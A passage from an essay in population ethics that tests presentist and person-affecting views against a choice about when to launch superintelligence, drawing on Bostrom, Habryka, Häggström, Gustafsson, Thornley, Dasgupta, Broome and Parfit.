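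So exploitation mainly threatens presentists who don't look ahead. Those who do avoid the trader, though they may have to accept a plan they like much less than the one they could have had with a binding promise.

### Offering earlier generations the same gamble

In his exchange with Bostrom, Habryka also thought the same analysis would have implied that any earlier generation should gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. If people had followed it, he thought, humanity would probably have died out long ago.

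Suppose an alchemist in 1600 had discovered an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. If the average person had 30 years left without the elixir, taking it would have raised their life expectancy to 70 more years. Under the simple go/no-go comparison, the people of 1600 should have taken it. If they had, we would almost certainly not exist. A presentist today must still say that refusing it would have been a mistake, because only the people alive in 1600 counted when the decision was made.

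The smallest chance of success they should have accepted depends on how long they would live if they succeeded and how they valued distant years. For a life of 1,400 years, they needed a chance above 2.1%. For a million years, 0.003% would have been enough, which fits Habryka's description. But if they discounted future years at 3%, they should have refused any chance below about 47%, even for an endless life.

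The objection is overstated as history. No elixir in 1600 had any real prospect of making people immortal, and none threatened to kill everyone. If the chance of gaining 1,400 years of life had been one in a million, the expected gain would have been about half a day. But Habryka's example is a fair test of the principle, and a presentist who doesn't discount the future has to accept the gamble at 5%.

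Habryka also compared the view to that of someone who wants to avoid death and doesn't care how many others they kill. This is unfair to presentists, who count every living person equally and treat each death in a failed launch as a loss. Another commenter pointed out that some people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold person-affecting views.

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one component of a more plausible view, or a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral view has delegates according to how credible it is, and the delegates bargain over what to do. If ethics is complicated, he said, it may help to study one element at a time, as his earlier papers had done with the impersonal perspective.

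This is a better defense of Bostrom's project than of presentism. A parliament with many delegates for later generations would probably reject the elixir, but only because other views had outvoted the presentists, who would still favor drinking it.

Habryka agreed that it is worth working out what follows if one accepts a moral view, but complained that the paper often leaves out the "if", as when it states flatly that building superintelligence is like risky surgery. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made a harsher version of this complaint, calling Bostrom's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that would let him disown reckless recommendations as mere calculations. Häggström thought Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis now and leaving the impersonal one for a future that might never come.

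Häggström also criticised Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He accepted that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a complete ban, but thought anyone building superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. Bostrom had told another critic that people can study the costs and benefits of a choice without settling who should make it, as a patient's advisers do before an operation.

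Most of this concerns how Bostrom presented his results, not whether a changing verdict is a defect. Consent would protect living people from a gamble they don't want, but not those who come later. For example, the founders of a ban could unanimously consent to a compulsory launch in year 150 in return for a trivial benefit.

### When the verdict depends on what people do

Actualism, which counts everyone who ever actually exists, seems to avoid the problem with the school board, because the pupils will exist and so count in 2026. But Gustafsson (2024) explains in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that under actualism, what people ought to do can depend on what they actually do, which philosophers call normative variance.

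The table shows the total welfare of the founders and of the people born later in two invented examples of a ban. Both examples assume that nobody is born after a launch. The actualist adds up the welfare of everyone who actually exists, counting a person's welfare as zero in any outcome where that person doesn't exist.

| Lives of people born under the ban | If people launch now | If people keep the ban | Actualist verdict if they launch | Actualist verdict if they keep the ban |
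| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Founders 60 | Founders 40, later people 80 | Launching was right | Keeping the ban was right |
| Miserable | Founders 30 | Founders 40, later people −50 | Launching was wrong | Keeping the ban was wrong |

In the first example, whatever people do turns out to be right. If they launch, only the founders ever exist, and 60 is better than 40. If they keep the ban, the later people count too, and 120 is better than 60. In the second example, both choices turn out to be wrong. An actualist gets no useful advice beforehand in either case.

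Presentism doesn't have this defect. Whatever the founders choose, they are the only people who count when they decide, so they should launch in the first example and keep the ban in the second.

Gustafsson's new argument concerns choices made in stages. His example involves two people, Alice and Bob, but the same numbers fit a superintelligence ban if Alice represents the ban's founders and Bob represents the people born under it.

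| What people do | Welfare of the founders | Welfare of people born under the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch immediately | 3 | Never exist |
| Adopt the ban and launch late | 2 | 5 |
| Adopt the ban and launch early | 4 | 1 |

If the founders adopt the ban, they and the people born under it will all exist when it is time to choose between an early and a late launch. Everyone will then count, and the late launch will have the higher total, 7 against 5. The founders foresee that they would get 2 from the ban and a late launch but 3 from launching immediately, so they launch immediately. The people who would have been born under the ban then never exist, so for an actualist they never count. Only the founders count, and they get 3 when the ban followed by an early launch would have given them 4.

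Gustafsson thinks this cannot be right, since a moral view should not require choices that are worse for everyone it counts. He considers whether actualists could avoid this by aiming for the best available plan without asking whether they would stick to it. The founders would then adopt the ban hoping to get 4, but later people would choose the late launch, and the founders would get 2.

His target is actualism, but presentists face the same problem if the later people are already alive at the second choice. The example with slow safety research has this structure, since founders who foresee the delays launch immediately, although a later date would be better for them if they could enforce it.

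How much this counts against presentism depends on who makes the second choice. If one person makes both choices, it is strange that she can't achieve the outcome that is best by her initial standard. If a later population makes the second choice, the founders simply lack control over other people, and a good theory might leave them in the same position.

Presentism does better than actualism in another of Gustafsson's cases. The first choice is whether to stop, which gives Alice 2, or go on to a second choice. The second choice is between creating Bob, which gives Alice 1 and Bob 7, and not creating him, which gives Alice 3. An actualist expects to create Bob at the second choice, so stops at the first and leaves Alice with 2, though she could have had 3 in a world with the same population. A presentist would not count Bob before he existed, so would go on to the second choice, decline to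 create him and give Alice 3.

### Who counts as the same person

Thornley gives a short argument against all these views in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*. On a person-affecting view, what we ought to do can depend on whether someone in one situation is the same person as someone in another. But questions of personal identity may be empty, meaning there is no answer to discover and we can only stipulate one. If so, Thornley argues, our obligations can't depend on them, and person-affecting views are false.

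The question matters to a presentist who wants superintelligence launched for the sake of the living. Suppose a woman alive in 2026 survives for 1,400 years and by then has new memories, new values and a largely rebuilt brain. If whether she is still the same person is an empty question, it is also unclear how many of those years a presentist in 2026 should count.

Many philosophers would deny that the question is empty. The argument might also undermine promises, debts and punishments, since they seem to depend on identity as well. Thornley has some sympathy for the argument but doesn't rely on it. His main argument uses imaginary cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views either face versions of the problems that impersonal views face or lose the concern for particular people that made them attractive.

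### Dasgupta's generation-relative ethics

The economist Partha Dasgupta has developed the fullest defence of letting the verdict change. In Dasgupta (1988), *Lives and well-being*, he argued that we should not expect to find a single ethical ordering of outcomes when the size of future generations is itself open to choice. What is better depends on which population is judging. Each population gives its own members full weight and other people a weight of t, somewhere between zero and one:

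value = members' welfare + t × other people's welfare.

Presentism is roughly the case where t is zero. Dasgupta thinks good lives add value, so his theory can treat extinction as a loss to more than the living.

In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, Broome (1996) sets out how a population should decide under this theory. It first groups the options by who would exist in them. From each group, it picks the option with the highest total for all of those people. Then it compares the options it picked, using its own weights.

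This gives the right answer for the school board. If the same pupils will exist whichever curriculum the board chooses, the good curriculum wins at the first stage, even if t is zero. The board may give little weight to whether more children are born, but it must plan for the children who will be there as if they already counted. *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of Dasgupta's book, quotes him on parents who reason this way, giving less weight to children they might have while knowing that they will want to share equally with any they do have.

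The same procedure settles the three-way choice in Gustafsson's table. The two options with a ban contain the same people, so the procedure eliminates the early launch in favour of the late one. The founders then compare 3 from an immediate launch with 2 + 5t from the ban. If t is above one fifth, they choose the ban, and their successors will have no reason to change the launch date. If t is lower, they launch immediately.

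Broome finds a weakness in the sorting that is especially serious for a ban. The sorting depends on exactly who exists, and even small policy changes affect who is born. If the founders announce the launch date on the first day, different children will be born depending on whether the date is early or late. The late launch then no longer eliminates the early one. The founders compare 4 + t with 2 + 5t and choose the early launch if t is below one half. But once the children are alive, they and the surviving founders will prefer the late launch, so the reversal returns. It would also return for the school board if the few pounds each household saved affected when couples conceived.

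One remedy is to sort options by the number of people instead of their identities. Broome thinks this would give better answers but would undermine Dasgupta's reason for the theory. Dasgupta compares a population to a family, whose members have special claims on one another that outsiders lack. This comparison depends on who the people are, so it can't justify sorting options only by how many people there are.

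Broome also doubts that possible people are like outsiders. A family may put its own interests ahead of a stranger's interest in coming in, but someone who may never exist has no interest in being created, so there is no competing interest to outweigh. Dasgupta agrees that creating people doesn't serve their interests and says that good lives are simply part of the good. Broome replies that, if so, special claims between members can't explain why a population should give those lives less weight.

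He then asks what parents should do just before they conceive a second child, if they can already fix how they will divide their resources. They should favour the first child by the existing family's standard, but divide things equally by the enlarged family's. It seems absurd that they should work for one arrangement until conception and for the other afterwards, especially as the same parents belong to both families. Broome thinks they should follow the enlarged family's standard from the start, but he can't see what the existing family's standard is for if it doesn't determine what that family should do.

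The founders of a ban and the people of year 25 overlap, which weakens the reply that different generations are different judges. A presentist who lives through both dates has to explain why her own judgment should change when other people's children are born.

Dasgupta, in *Birth and Death* (2016), answers that the theory looks incoherent only to someone who tries to compare outcomes from outside any actual state of affairs. We always judge from within one, and it matters which. He also concludes that each generation is a trustee of the capital it inherits. His account makes sense of a standard that changes as the population does, but it doesn't fully answer Broome. The parents in Broome's example are judging from a particular family at a particular time, and they still seem to have reason to use the standard of a family that doesn't exist yet.

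### What a presentist could change

A presentist could count everyone who will ever exist, from the beginning. Calvo and Obstfeld's work suggests this remedy, and it gives the pupils a good curriculum. But who will exist depends on people's choices. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, imagines a woman, Clare, who can conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet if she doesn't, her choice is worse for nobody who ever exists, because waiting would have meant that her actual child was never born. Parfit concludes that we can explain what is wrong with her choice only by considering the child she could have had.

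A presentist could go that far and still deny that it is better for more people to exist, since Clare has one child either way. That leaves open whether extinction matters beyond the deaths it causes. Parfit imagines everyone giving up having children in order to live for a thousand years, so that history ends when they die. He thinks this would probably be very much worse than humanity continuing. A presentist who agreed would have moved to something like the impersonal view. In the main example, they would then have to wait until year 217 to launch, long after all the founders had died.

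Presentists could instead adopt a lasting policy and keep to it. If the founders' launch date in year 25 were final, nobody could lose through repeated delays. But when that year came, a presentist would have to launch even though postponing would be better by her own standard. She might do so out of loyalty to the older people who had waited, but presentism alone gives her no reason to. She would also need to explain why the founders should choose the policy, since every other generation would choose a different one.

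She could instead accept that the verdict changes, and ask only which launch date is best for the people of a given year. If she foresaw the later changes, she could avoid endless delay and most forms of exploitation. But in the example with slow research she would launch at once, at a risk of 85%, because she couldn't rely on her successors to keep to a later date. She would also have to say that the school board was right to choose the bad curriculum in 2026 and right to pay to replace it in 2029.

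Giving later people a small weight, as Dasgupta does, would make such results less common. But Broome points out that with any positive weight, a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a happy child ought to have one. Many people adopt a person-affecting view because they think the couple may do as they like.
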